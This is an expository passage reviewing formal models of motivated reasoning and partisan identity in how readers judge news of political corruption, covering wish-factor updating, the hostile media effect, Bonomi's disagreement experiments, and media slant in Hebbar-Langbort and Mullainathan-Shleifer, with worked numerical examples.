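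### Identity in earlier economic models

Hebbar and Langbort cite two earlier economic models, in which identity affects what people do or which group they identify with. In *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) make a person's utility depend on their own actions, other people's actions and their self-image. Self-image depends on the social categories a person belongs to and on how well everyone's conduct fits the rules for those categories. Akerlof and Kranton do not assume that people know their own motives when they "choose" an action. The newspaper reader can be understood in the same way, and need not calculate anything.

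In the simplest example, everyone is a Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. A Green who prefers Activity Two gains V by doing it but loses I_s in self-image, so they refrain if I_s is larger than V. If they go ahead, the Green paired with them loses I_o. The paired Green can retaliate, which restores their identity but reduces their utility by c, so retaliating is worthwhile if c is smaller than I_o.

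If the offender in Akerlof and Kranton's model is a corrupt politician and the onlooker is a loyal supporter, the model predicts that the supporter will turn on the politician. Akerlof and Kranton describe scorn and ostracism as common ways for people to distance themselves from a group member who breaks the rules. Hebbar and Langbort's payoff instead gives the supporter a reason to defend the politician. The predictions differ because Akerlof and Kranton's onlooker knows what happened, whereas Hebbar and Langbort's supporter reads about it in a newspaper and can avoid the loss by not believing the report.

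Real supporters can do either. If denouncing a corrupt ally repaired most of the damage and cut Δ_I from 1 to 0.2, the reader with an identity weight of 0.45 would condemn at a 58% probability of guilt instead of 91%. If the two models combine in this way, supporters should see corruption more readily in parties that make it easy to disown a corrupt politician.

Shayo (2009), in *A Model of Social Identity with an Application to Political Economy*, goes further and lets people choose the group they identify with. A person's utility is:

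U = material payoff − β × distance² + γ × status

Distance measures how much the person differs from the group's typical member, status measures how the group compares with its rivals, and β and γ are their respective weights. In equilibrium, each person's actions and identity are the best available given what everyone else does. Shayo claims only that people tend to settle on groups that resemble them and have high status, not that they pick an identity deliberately.

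Shayo applies the model to poor voters who may identify with their class or their nation. In one example, 70% of the population earn 50 and the rest earn 150. The poor want a tax rate of 50% if they identify with their class and 34% if they identify with the nation. The lower tax leaves their class further behind the rich, which makes identifying with the nation more attractive, so either identity can sustain itself for some values of distance.

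In Shayo's model, everyone agrees on how the groups rank. People can identify with a different group or raise their own group's status by voting for a policy, but they cannot protect that status by disbelieving bad news. Hebbar and Langbort allow such disbelief but fix each reader's group in advance. The evidence for identity payoffs is also mainly about how people act. *Social Identity and Economic Policy* (Shayo, 2019) reviews research on in-group bias and conformity to group norms in areas such as hiring, consumption and law enforcement. This research supports the idea that people make sacrifices for a group, but separate evidence is needed to show that they also get a payoff from their private beliefs.

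If partisans can also change groups, a supporter who accepts that the party's politician is corrupt has a reason to leave, because they now see the party as having lower status. Those who remain will include many who never believed the story. A survey of the party's supporters after a scandal could then find more denial than a survey before it, even if no one had become more biased.

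## How can biased updating be written as a formula?

The simplest way to let wishes change a reader's probabilities, and not only the verdict, is to add a term to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × wish factor

A reader with no stake in the answer has a wish factor of 1. In the bribery story, both partisans started at even odds, and a likelihood ratio of 3 should have taken them to 75%, but the supporter ended at 50% and the opponent at 90%. The formula gives these results if the supporter's wish factor is 1/3 and the opponent's is 3, since the odds are then 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1 for the supporter and 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 for the opponent.

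### Where the wish comes in

Thaler treats the wish as an imaginary extra signal that arrives with the news:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × exp(φ × difference in motive)

The difference in motive is how much more attractive the reader finds the claim being true than being false. Thaler calls φ the reader's susceptibility. If either φ or the difference in motive is zero, the last term is exp(0) = 1 and the reader follows Bayes' rule. If φ is 1 and the supporter finds guilt 1.1 units less attractive than innocence, the last term is exp(−1.1), or about 1/3. The supporter then updates as though a second newspaper, just as reliable as the first, had cleared the politician.

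*Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible* argues that the extra signal can be real. When people set goals, they have feelings that systematically support conclusions that suit those goals. Two groups with the same priors but opposite goals can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. The paper reports support for this model from five studies. In the bribery case, however, a supporter's dismay carries no information about whether money changed hands, so a supporter who counts it as evidence of innocence is applying Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong likelihood ratio.

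In Kahan's account, the wish changes the likelihood ratio itself. The reader's political outlook determines how much weight the evidence gets, so the supporter gives the bribery story a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 3 and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. Kahan calls this the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm in an essay for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project.

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) models people whose interests affect their beliefs as if those interests were evidence. Thaler interprets this as people's wishes entering their priors. On this reading, the supporter would put the odds of guilt at 1 to 3 before any news coverage, and the story would bring them back to even. A single parameter sets the strength and direction of the bias. It is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists, who overestimate the chance of whatever they dread. A pessimistic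 supporter would find the bribery story more convincing than a neutral reader does.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mayraz (2008) derives the form of the distortion from the assumption that the distortion stays the same when the same amount is added to every payoff. This means that only differences between payoffs matter. Suppose the politician may be honest, careless or corrupt, and the supporter prefers honest to careless by one unit and careless to corrupt by another. If a one-unit difference doubles the odds of the preferred possibility relative to the other, the two-unit difference between honest and corrupt must quadruple them. The formula uses an exponential because equal differences in payoff multiply the odds by equal factors.

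In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019), a person first forms a correct Bayesian posterior, and what they wish were true affects only the conclusion they then settle on.

These accounts are hard to tell apart because the order of multiplication does not affect the result. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) notes that a distortion of this kind produces the same posterior whether it enters through the prior or through the likelihoods. The supporter's 50% after one story could therefore come from a slanted prior, a slanted reading of the story or an imaginary second newspaper.

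### What could separate the accounts

One way to separate them is to give readers more than one report. Suppose several independent newspapers report the bribe, each as reliable as the first. A wish in the prior counts only once, but a wish that affects how the supporter weighs evidence can count again with each report. With a wish factor of 1/3, the probabilities of guilt are:

| Reports read | Neutral reader | Supporter, wish counted once | Supporter, wish counted every time |
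|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% | 50% |

If the wish is in the prior, the supporter is biased before reading anything but catches up with an unbiased reader as reports accumulate. If it affects every report, the supporter starts out unbiased but never learns. A weaker wish, with a factor of 1/2, would cut each likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, so the supporter would learn slowly. In practice, the factor may also change between reports, because the supporter may run out of excuses.

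In Little's model, a reader who remembers the unbiased posterior shifts it toward what they want to believe only once, at the end. Little suggests that people may instead remember only the biased conclusion, in which case they bias it again with every report.

The order of information offers another way to test whether loyalty changes how people weigh evidence or what they finally conclude. Suppose people read the bribery story before learning the politician's party. If loyalty changes how they weigh evidence as they read it, the party label should come too late to cause much bias. If loyalty affects the final conclusion, the label should matter just as much as if it had come first. Little and Nunnari use order this way in an experiment with real party endorsements of ballot propositions. Bayesian readers should reach the same final belief whatever the order, but people may not if one piece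 of information changes their motives for processing another.

News with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information, but people's reactions to it can help show whether wishes affect updating or only priors. If wishes affect only priors, such news should not change a reader's belief. In Thaler's model, readers also respond to an imaginary signal that comes with the news, so their belief can change. In Thaler's experiment, people trusted uninformative messages more when the messages suited their party. This is evidence that wishes affect updating, but it cannot separate Thaler's theory from Kahan's, which Thaler considers similar.

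Kahan proposes studying new issues, on which people have no meaningful priors. Without an earlier belief to protect, people cannot show confirmation bias, but their political outlook can still affect how they weigh the evidence. However, a partisan split on a new issue would not rule out Mayraz's model, because people may lean towards the answer they would like to be true as soon as they understand the question.

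Researchers can also create the wish themselves, as Mayraz did by randomly giving people a financial stake in an asset's price before they predicted it from a chart. Their predictions shifted towards the prices that would benefit them. The bias was smaller when the chart left people less uncertain, but it did not depend on how much they were paid for accuracy. If people were trading accuracy against pleasant beliefs, higher pay should have reduced the bias, so the result is easier to explain if wishes affect beliefs without any such calculation. However, the experiment tested financial stakes, not loyalty to a group.

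### The cost of distorting a belief

Some models do describe a trade-off. In lecture slides, Leahy (2017) models people as choosing their beliefs but facing a penalty for moving away from the belief they would otherwise hold. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

For a yes-or-no question, let m be the undistorted probability of guilt and p the probability the reader adopts. Let g be how much more pleasant guilt is to believe than innocence, and c the cost of distortion. The reader chooses p to maximise:

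g × p − c × [p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))]

At the best choice, a slightly higher p would add as much cost as pleasure. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

g = c × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(m/(1 − m))]

Rearranging this gives a familiar result:

p/(1 − p) = m/(1 − m) × exp(g/c)

The exponential wish factor therefore follows from the penalty for self-deception, and a higher penalty brings it closer to 1. With m = 75%, g = −1.1 and c = 1, the supporter again ends at 50%.

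Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, charge people for any move away from their prior, even one the evidence justifies. They argue that changing one's mind takes mental effort and can cost a person friends. If a is the weight a reader puts on explaining the evidence, solving their model for a yes-or-no question gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(a/c) × exp(g/c)

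When a and c are both 1, this has the same form as Thaler's formula. The supporter ends at 50% and the opponent at 90%. If c rises to 10, the opponent reaches only about 55%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 5. They agree more only because both stay close to where they started, and neither is near the 75% the evidence warrants. Hyland and Albarracin found a similar pattern when they simulated two agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite preferences. Raising the cost of changing beliefs brought the agents closer together, though not necessarily closer to the Bayesian answer.

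The form of the penalty also affects whether bias can reduce a probability to zero. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) shows that people shift probability towards pleasant possibilities under a broad class of cost functions. Under some of these functions, people give an unpleasant possibility zero probability, which the paper calls cognitive censoring. The exponential formula never does this, because multiplying positive odds by a positive number cannot produce zero. If supporters sincerely ruled out an ally's guilt when the evidence left it possible, that would be evidence against the exponential formula.

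### Settling on a conclusion

Little's reader does not adopt a whole new set of probabilities. The reader chooses the single conclusion that maximises:

log(posterior probability) + v

Here v is the value of holding the conclusion, regardless of whether it is true. If v is the same for every conclusion, the reader picks the most probable one.

For a politician who is either guilty or clean, the reader concludes "guilty" when the odds of guilt exceed exp(v(clean) − v(guilty)), where v is the value the reader places on each conclusion. If a supporter values innocence 1.1 units more than guilt, the odds must exceed about 3 to 1. The first bribery story raises the supporter's odds to this threshold, and a second raises them well past it.

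The logarithm penalizes conclusions more heavily as they become less plausible. As the probability of innocence approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so enough evidence of guilt can overcome a wish of any finite strength to believe in innocence. Little's formula is therefore a better fit than Hebbar and Langbort's payoff for the limits that Kunda found.

Rigoli's readers also choose a conclusion, but they pick the one with the highest expected reward:

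expected reward of accepting H = P(H) × reward if H is true + P(not H) × reward if H is false

The probabilities depend partly on general beliefs about society. For example, a reader's view of whether state intervention helps the economy affects whether they think unemployment benefits encourage people to look for work. Evidence about state intervention is therefore also indirect evidence about benefits. Rigoli predicts that unemployed people will be more willing to believe that benefits encourage job seeking, because this belief is more advantageous for them.

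In the bribery story, the rewards determine how much proof a supporter needs before condemning an ally. Suppose the supporter loses 3 points for condemning an innocent ally, 1 point for clearing a guilty one, and nothing for being right. The supporter then condemns the ally only when the odds of guilt exceed 3 to 1, as in the example from Little's model. But in Rigoli's model, no amount of evidence leads to a guilty verdict if the supporter would rather believe a guilty ally is innocent than know the truth.

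### Why weak evidence leaves more room

Judgements of politicians are often matters of degree. Suppose readers rate a politician's performance on a scale where 0 is average, and a reader's Bayesian posterior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The variance measures how uncertain the reader is. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this curve at any rating x is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), so Little's reader chooses x to maximise:

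−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + v(x)

Raising x slightly changes the first term at a rate of −(x − μ)/σ² and the second at a rate of v′, the extra value of a slightly better opinion. At the best conclusion these cancel, which gives:

x − μ = v′ × σ²

The left-hand side is the distortion, which is how far the conclusion is from the one the evidence best supports. If v′ is constant, doubling either the wish or the uncertainty doubles the distortion.

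Suppose a supporter with v′ = 1 starts with a belief whose variance is 1 and reads articles whose random errors each have a variance of 0.5. Before reading anything, the supporter rates the politician 1 point too high. One article reduces the variance to 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and the distortion falls to 0.33. After four independent articles, the variance is 1/9 and the distortion is 0.11. Mayraz's finding of less bias under less uncertainty fits this pattern, but it does not favour Little's model over an exponential wish factor, because multiplying a normal distribution by exp(v′x) also moves its mean by v′ × σ².

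Little considers a supporter who always wants to think better of a politician on their side but gains less from each improvement in opinion. This supporter gains most from a kinder conclusion when the news is worst, so the worst news produces the largest distortion. The supporter's opinion still falls as the news gets worse, but by less than it should.

### Blaming the newspaper

A bad article may reflect a bad politician, a hostile newspaper or chance. Little represents this as:

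signal = performance − press bias + noise

Positive press bias means that the newspaper is unfair to the politician. Suppose readers begin with no opinion on performance or press bias, so they expect both to be 0. Each has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The article then gives the politician a score of −2.

The signal has a total variance of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Performance accounts for 1/2.5 of this, or 40%, so a neutral reader attributes 40% of the bad score to performance and estimates performance at −0.8. Press bias accounts for another 40%, so the reader estimates bias against the politician at 0.8. The reader attributes the remaining −0.4 to noise.

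Reading the article reduces the variance of performance to 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. It also links beliefs about the politician's performance and the newspaper's bias, which were previously unrelated. If the politician performed better than the article suggests, the newspaper is probably more biased. The covariance, which measures how strongly the two beliefs move together, is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

A supporter with v′ = +1 raises the rating of performance by 1 × 0.6, from −0.8 to −0.2. The supporter has no wish to think badly of the newspaper, but must now explain why such a decent politician got such a poor score. For each point added to performance, the most plausible estimate of press bias rises by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds of a point. Press bias therefore rises by two thirds of 0.6, which is 0.4, to 1.2. In general:

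shift in belief about press bias = v′ × covariance

For an opponent with v′ = −1, both shifts go the other way:

| Reader | v′ | Performance | Press bias against the politician | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | +1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Opponent | −1 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Both readers explain the same −2 coherently. The supporter splits it into −0.2, −1.2 and −0.6, and the opponent splits it into −1.4, −0.4 and −0.2.

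Little argues that the supporter's wish to think well of the politician produces both their good opinion of the politician and their distrust of the newspaper, so the distrust does not cause the good opinion. But the wish has a larger effect when people are uncertain about the newspaper's bias. If everyone knew that the newspaper was unbiased, the variance of performance would be 1/3 and the supporter's distortion would be 0.33 instead of 0.6.

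More articles from the same newspaper would help only a little, because they would average out the noise but not the newspaper's bias. The variance of performance would never fall below 0.5. The readers would also become more certain that, if the politician was good, the newspaper was unfair, and the covariance would rise from 0.4 towards 0.5. Long exposure to one source could therefore increase disagreement about its fairness. Reports from newspapers with independent biases would do more to bring the readers' beliefs closer together.

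Little's model suggests that when readers are also unsure how accurate a newspaper is, the strongest partisans will doubt the accuracy of all neutral media, because an unreliable source leaves them freer to believe what they like. They may even put more trust in less accurate sources.

### When both sides think the press is against them

The model helps explain the hostile media effect, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute see the same coverage as biased against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students at Stanford the same television news coverage of the 1982 massacre at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Each side noticed more negative than positive references to itself and expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against it. Within each group, students who knew more about the events saw more bias.

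Changing the article's score from −2 to 0 reproduces this pattern, in which both sides consider a balanced article unfair to them. A neutral reader now puts both performance and press bias at 0. The supporter puts performance at 0.6 and bias against the politician at 0.4. The opponent puts them at −0.6 and −0.4, and so thinks the newspaper favours the politician.

After the score of −2, all three readers agree that the newspaper is biased against the politician but disagree about how much. Researchers have found this pattern with openly slanted coverage and call it the relative hostile media effect.

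Other evidence fits Little's model less well. Gunther and Schmitt gave people the same text about genetically modified food either as a newspaper story or as a student essay. The hostile media effect appeared for the newspaper story but not for the essay, and people tended to think the essay's arguments supported their own view. The model implies that readers should also suspect a student of bias when they disagree with the essay, unless they were already sure that students are unbiased. People may be especially sensitive to bias in sources that could influence a large audience, and the model doesn't include this sensitivity.

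Truth-seeking readers could also disagree about the press if they start with different expectations of the politician. Suppose a reader has no wish to think well of the politician but expects a performance of 1. After the score of −2, this reader puts performance at −0.2 and press bias at 1.2, as the supporter does. A truth-seeker who starts at −1 reaches the same estimates as the opponent.

Asking people their opinions beforehand may not solve the problem. Before reading anything, the supporter has a variance of 1 and would already rate the politician at 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A researcher would record this as a prior and conclude that the supporter updated perfectly. Little warns that the directional motive may have produced the apparent prior. To detect the motive, the researcher would need to change what readers want without changing what they know, as Mayraz did by randomly assigning stakes.

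Little assumes that readers care about the politician and not about the newspaper, but concedes that belief in liberal media bias may be central to conservative identity in the United States. Such readers would also want to believe that the newspaper is biased, so their opinion of it could be distorted even when the politician's reputation was not at stake.

### When the speaker belongs to the other side

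Loyalty can also depend on who gives the information. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2026) ran survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults to test whether a speaker's moral views affect how people respond to their economic advice. In the main experiment, some people read a message for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Others read the same message along with the speaker's statement for or against abortion rights. Bonomi had already asked participants for their own views on abortion.

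Disagreement about abortion made the trade advice much less persuasive. When the speaker favoured the treaty, support for it among people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion was 13 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the trade advice, and 11 points lower than among people who had read no message. When the speaker opposed the treaty, disagreement about abortion raised support for it by 20 points. Agreement about abortion had almost no effect in either case.

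A Bayesian reader might trust a speaker with different moral values less, for example because the speaker may want different things from economic policy. But if learning that the speaker is an opponent on abortion lowers the reader's trust, learning that the speaker is an ally must raise it. This is because people who read only the trade advice don't know the speaker's view on abortion, so their trust should be an average of how much they would trust an ally and an opponent.

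In a follow-up, about 40% of those who guessed the speaker's view on abortion thought the speaker disagreed with them. If support is a fair measure of belief, a 13-point loss from disagreement should come with a gain of about 8.5 points from agreement. Bonomi found a gain of 2.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Support for the treaty was already high, which may have left little room for an increase. That limit can't explain the result for the message against the treaty, for which the same calculation predicts an effect of more than 13 points but Bonomi found less than 1.

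Bonomi therefore proposes a posterior with an identity term:

log odds with identity = log odds from the economic message alone + η × d

The strength of the reader's group identity is η, which rises when the speaker says something the reader finds morally objectionable. The other term, d, measures how typical the recommended position seems of the reader's own group compared with the rival group. Suppose the economic message alone would leave the reader 75% sure that the treaty is a good idea, which is odds of 3 to 1, but the reader then comes to think that 40% of their own side and 60% of the other side support it. The relative typicality is 0.4/0.6 for supporting the treaty and 0.6/0.4 for opposing it. The first ratio divided by the second is 4/9, and d is the logarithm of 4/9. If η is 1, the reader's odds are multiplied by 4/9 and fall to 4 to 3, or about 57%. If the speaker is an ally,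 η stays close to zero and the reader stays near 75%.

This explains why disagreement has a large effect and agreement a small one, but only because Bonomi assumes that conflict activates identity and agreement does not. A further result supports the part of the model about speakers. In a follow-up where the messages came from non-partisan speakers, adding an anti-abortion statement reduced support for the treaty by 11 points among people who favoured abortion rights. The effect disappeared when they read the same two statements but believed that different people had made them, so merely thinking about abortion was apparently not enough to reduce support.

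The effect was smaller, at 8 points, in a second experiment in which a speaker combined a tax proposal with support for banning adoption by transgender people. Bonomi found little evidence of an effect in the opposite direction, from economic disagreement to moral views. The experiments did not measure η and d separately, and more complicated Bayesian models might also fit the results. The experiments also measured support for policies, which can change even when people's beliefs about what is true do not.

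### Choosing a convenient explanation

In Little's model, the reader considers all degrees of press bias at once. Real readers may instead choose between two explanations, such as that a careful newspaper exposed a crook or that a hostile one smeared an honest politician. Qiao tested how wishes affect beliefs when people face competing explanations.

In March 2025, 193 students at Purdue University took part in the experiment. They saw pictures of two carts, A and B, each holding an urn labelled X and an urn labelled Y. A computer picked an urn at random and drew a ball from it. The students saw only the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it came from an X urn. The two carts represented competing explanations, because the same colour could be evidence for X in one cart and for Y in the other.

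In one problem, the proportions of purple balls were:

| Cart | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% |
| B | 35% | 85% |

Suppose all four urns are equally likely and the ball is purple. If it came from cart A, the probability of X is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.25), or 74%. If it came from cart B, the probability is 29%. Cart B is the better explanation because 60% of its balls are purple, compared with 47.5% in cart A. A Bayesian weighs both carts and arrives at 49%. Someone using what Qiao calls best-fit updating considers only the better explanation, cart B, and arrives at 29%.

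Each student made 27 estimates with the same payment for either urn and 27 with a bonus of 20 tokens, or about 13 cents, whenever the computer had picked urn X. Students could also win 80 tokens for accurate estimates. The bonus gave them a reason to hope for X but no evidence that the computer had picked it.

Qiao's model multiplies the odds of X by a wish factor. *Twisting the truth* (Kovach, 2020) derives the general form of this rule from axioms about choice. The wish also makes explanations that favour X seem to fit better. In this problem, a best-fit reader switches from cart B to cart A when the wish factor passes 0.30/0.175, or about 1.7. At that point, the reader's probability of X jumps from 41% to 83%. A Bayesian with the same wish moves smoothly from 49% to 62%.

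Qiao used the estimates made without a bonus to classify 132 students as Bayesian, 33 as best-fit and 28 as mostly sticking to their priors. The bonus raised the estimated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among best-fit students and 0.5 among Bayesian students, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how many errors they made, 63 students counted as best-fit, and the increases were 4.9 points for best-fit students and 0.1 for Bayesian students.

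Qiao attributes this to best-fit students switching to the cart that favoured X. In the problem above, seven students gave nearly perfect best-fit answers without the bonus. With it, six of them jumped close to the answers implied by the other cart. The model also predicts a larger effect when the two carts fit almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but were too imprecise to confirm it.

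The difference between the groups also seems too large to come from their updating rules alone. For a belief near 50%, a half-point shift corresponds to a wish factor of only about 1.02, but a switch in any of Qiao's problems requires a factor of at least 1.5. Either the best-fit students had stronger wishes, or they judged the fits so roughly that a slight preference often changed their choice. Qiao asked the students for their beliefs but not which cart they had in mind, so the experiment could not show directly how often they switched.

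If readers treat political news the same way, giving supporters both explanations of the bribery story may not make them fairer. It could help those who weigh the two, but others may just accept the smear explanation outright. An experimenter could test this by asking partisans which explanation they accept and how likely they think it is that the politician is guilty.

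## What happens when news sources serve readers who want a certain answer?

A newspaper that wants its readers to know the truth may still have to mislead them if some true reports are so unwelcome that readers would stop believing the paper. Hebbar and Langbort study this problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The news source knows each politician's party and whether the politician is corrupt, and it commits to a rule for turning those facts into a report of "corrupt" or "not corrupt". Readers know the rule and see the report, but don't see the politician's party. They then choose the verdict with the highest payoff, which depends on both accuracy and identity.

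The source does well when readers' verdicts are correct, but it loses everything if either party's readers stop believing it. Readers believe the source if their verdicts always match its reports. The source therefore looks for the most accurate reporting rule under which both parties' readers will believe it.

### When readers will accept the whole truth

Suppose that half of all politicians belong to each party, that corruption is equally common in both, and that the source always tells the truth. A reader who sees "not corrupt" then knows that the politician is clean, but thinks there is an even chance that the politician is an opponent. The two verdicts are worth:

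judging clean: λ_a − ½ × λ_sΔ_O

judging corrupt: −½ × λ_sΔ_I

The reader accepts the report if the first is at least as large as the second, which means:

λ_s(Δ_O − Δ_I) ≤ 2λ_a

Both readerships have to meet this condition. A truthful report of "corrupt" is never a problem. Hebbar and Langbort assume that clearing an opponent lowers a reader's identity payoff at least as much as condemning an ally does, so when the party is hidden, both the identity payoff and the evidence push readers towards a guilty verdict.

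This is why the source always reports corrupt politicians as corrupt. Reporting one as clean would make "not corrupt" reports less believable, and readers already resist those reports. Reporting a clean politician as corrupt can help, because it changes the mix of parties among the politicians reported clean.

The condition is harder to meet when the gap between the two costs is wider. If the costs are equal, the left-hand side is zero and the source can tell the truth even to readers who care about almost nothing except identity. If clearing an opponent is much more painful than condemning an ally, the source has to start smearing people at a fairly low identity weight. Hebbar and Langbort appear to state the reverse in the third part of Claim 4.2, as printed, where the quality of reporting improves as the gap grows, but their constraints do not support that reading.

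### Who gets smeared

In one of Hebbar and Langbort's examples, every reader loses 1 by condemning an ally. Party A's readers lose 2 by clearing an opponent, and party B's readers lose 3.5. All readers have the same identity weight s and an accuracy weight of 1 − s. Party A's readers accept fully truthful reporting as long as s ≤ 2(1 − s), or up to an s of about 0.67. Party B's readers accept it only as long as 2.5s ≤ 2(1 − s), or up to about 0.44. Because the source has to keep both groups, it can report fully truthfully only when s is at most about 0.44.

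At s = 0.5, a party B reader would reject a report of "not corrupt" even knowing that the source never lies. Clearing the politician is worth 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 × 3.5 = −0.375, which is worse than the −½ × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 from condemning the politician. The reader would be certain of being wrong, but would avoid the risk of having cleared someone from party A.

The source can win this reader back by reporting some of party A's clean politicians as corrupt. A politician who is reported clean is then more likely to come from party B, which makes a clean verdict less painful for party B's readers. If x is the share of party A's clean politicians that the source smears, party B's readers believe the source when:

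x ≥ (4.5s − 2)/(4.5s − 1)

At s = 0.5 this gives 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the source smears a fifth of them. Party A's politicians suffer because party B's readers are more hostile, not because of anything the politicians did.

Smearing has a limit, because it leaves more opponents among the politicians reported clean, which makes "not corrupt" harder for party A's readers to accept. They keep believing the source only while x ≤ 2 − 3s. The two limits meet at s = 5/9, or about 0.56, where the source smears a third of party A's clean politicians. Beyond that point, no mix of parties satisfies both readerships, and the source can never report "not corrupt". It calls every politician corrupt, so readers learn nothing from its reports.

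If half of all politicians are corrupt, the results are:

| Identity weight | Clean party A politicians reported corrupt | Clean party B politicians reported corrupt | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.55 | 32% | 0% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy falls gradually up to the limit and then drops suddenly. Just below the limit, about one report in twelve is wrong, and just above it, half are. A small rise in the identity weight could therefore make a fairly reliable source unreliable. A small rise in the accuracy weight, which reminders to think about accuracy are meant to produce, could have the opposite effect.

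The collapse into blanket accusation also depends on corruption being common. Readers believe blanket accusations only if they would have condemned a politician without any news. Just above the limit, party A's readers would condemn a politician without news if more than about 19% of politicians were corrupt. In a less corrupt country, they would reject blanket accusations too, and no reporting rule would keep readers on both sides.

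### If readers know the politician's party

These results depend largely on readers not knowing the politician's party. Once they know it, the source can no longer make a clean verdict more comfortable by changing the mix. Party B's readers will then clear a party A politician only if 3.5s ≤ 1 − s, so truthful reporting fails when the identity weight s exceeds about 0.22, instead of 0.44.

Above 0.22, party B's readers reject every report that a party A politician is clean, so the source could keep them only by calling all of party A's politicians corrupt. That fails too, because party A's readers would need the probability of guilt to be at least 64% before they condemned one of their own. If half the politicians are corrupt, a blanket accusation leaves the probability at 50%, and party A's readers stop believing the source. When readers know each politician's party, a source that has to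 please everybody soon has no rule to offer, whereas Hebbar and Langbort's source always finds one in this example, even if it is useless.

The other questionable assumption is that losing one readership is as bad as losing both. Suppose the party is hidden again and s = 0.6, where the shared source calls everyone corrupt. A source that wrote only for party A's readers could tell them the whole truth. A source that wrote only for party B's readers would call 41% of party A's clean politicians corrupt, but about 90% of its reports would be correct if half of all politicians were corrupt. Both readerships would learn more from a source of their own than from the shared one, which gives them no information because it has to keep everyone's trust.

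That conclusion relies on sources that care about accuracy. Many news organisations have to make money, and some belong to people with political aims.

### Papers that compete for readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, let papers choose their audience and assume that they want only profit. Readers hold a belief b about some quantity and like news that agrees with it, though they also dislike slant. When the evidence is d and the paper prints n, a reader's payoff is:

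value of news − k × (n − d)² − h × (n − b)² − price

Here k is the dislike of slant and h is the wish for confirmation. A reader with h = 0 wants only the facts. In a market of such readers papers don't slant at all, and competition just makes them cheaper. For everyone else, the most satisfying story lies between the evidence and the belief:

n = (k × d + h × b)/(k + h)

If all readers share the same belief, two competing papers print the same slanted story that a monopolist would have printed, but sell it for less. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that coverage of foreign countries, or of crimes by members of a disliked group, may fit this pattern.

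When readers are divided, as they are about politicians, competition between papers makes slant worse. Suppose papers report on a politician's honesty, where 0 is average. Readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 (the fiercest opponents) to +1 (the most loyal supporters), and k and h are both 1. The evidence is mildly bad, at −0.4. A monopolist who wants to sell to everyone slants towards the average belief and prints −0.2. Two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, and print −0.95 and +0.55. The most loyal supporter would prefer +0.3, so the friendly paper is more flattering than any reader wants.

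The papers go to these extremes because doing so lets them charge more. If the papers are similar, each can win readers in the middle with a small discount. The further apart they are, the less a discount achieves and the more both can charge. In this example the price is 2 if the papers slant towards −1 and +1, and 3 if they slant towards −1.5 and +1.5. A paper that moved out still further would lose more from readers switching to its rival than it gained from the higher price. A single owner of both papers would face no competition and would not slant them beyond the readers' own views.

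Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that people can't infer readers' beliefs from how biased their newspapers are. They also warn that adding a moderate channel to a market may make the existing ones more extreme. Readers may not notice these biases. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan explains that "what matters is accuracy as judged by the consumer". He gives the example of CBS viewers who find CBS accurate and Fox News biased, while Fox viewers think the opposite.

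Someone who reads both newspapers can get a much more accurate picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant the news by leaving facts out, never by making them up. The friendly newspaper omits some of the damaging facts about the politician and the hostile one omits some of the favourable facts, so the two together contain everything. If both lean the same way, reading the more slanted one adds nothing to what the other prints. Disagreement among readers therefore improves accuracy more than competition does, at least for the few people who read widely. Their example is the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, in which the left-wing press looked for excuses and the right-wing press looked for proof, and together they reported most of the truth.

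This remedy would work less well against Hebbar and Langbort's source, which publishes false verdicts. A person who reads in one paper that a politician is corrupt and in another that the politician is clean gets two contradictory verdicts but no extra facts for deciding between them.

The two models also differ in what they assume readers want. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers like to have their beliefs confirmed, so a newspaper could profit from proving a disillusioned supporter's suspicions about an ally. In Hebbar and Langbort's model, the same story would make that supporter worse off. For most partisans, news that confirms their beliefs is also news they would like to be true, so the slant of real newspapers is weak evidence for either model.

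### Sources that want a particular decision

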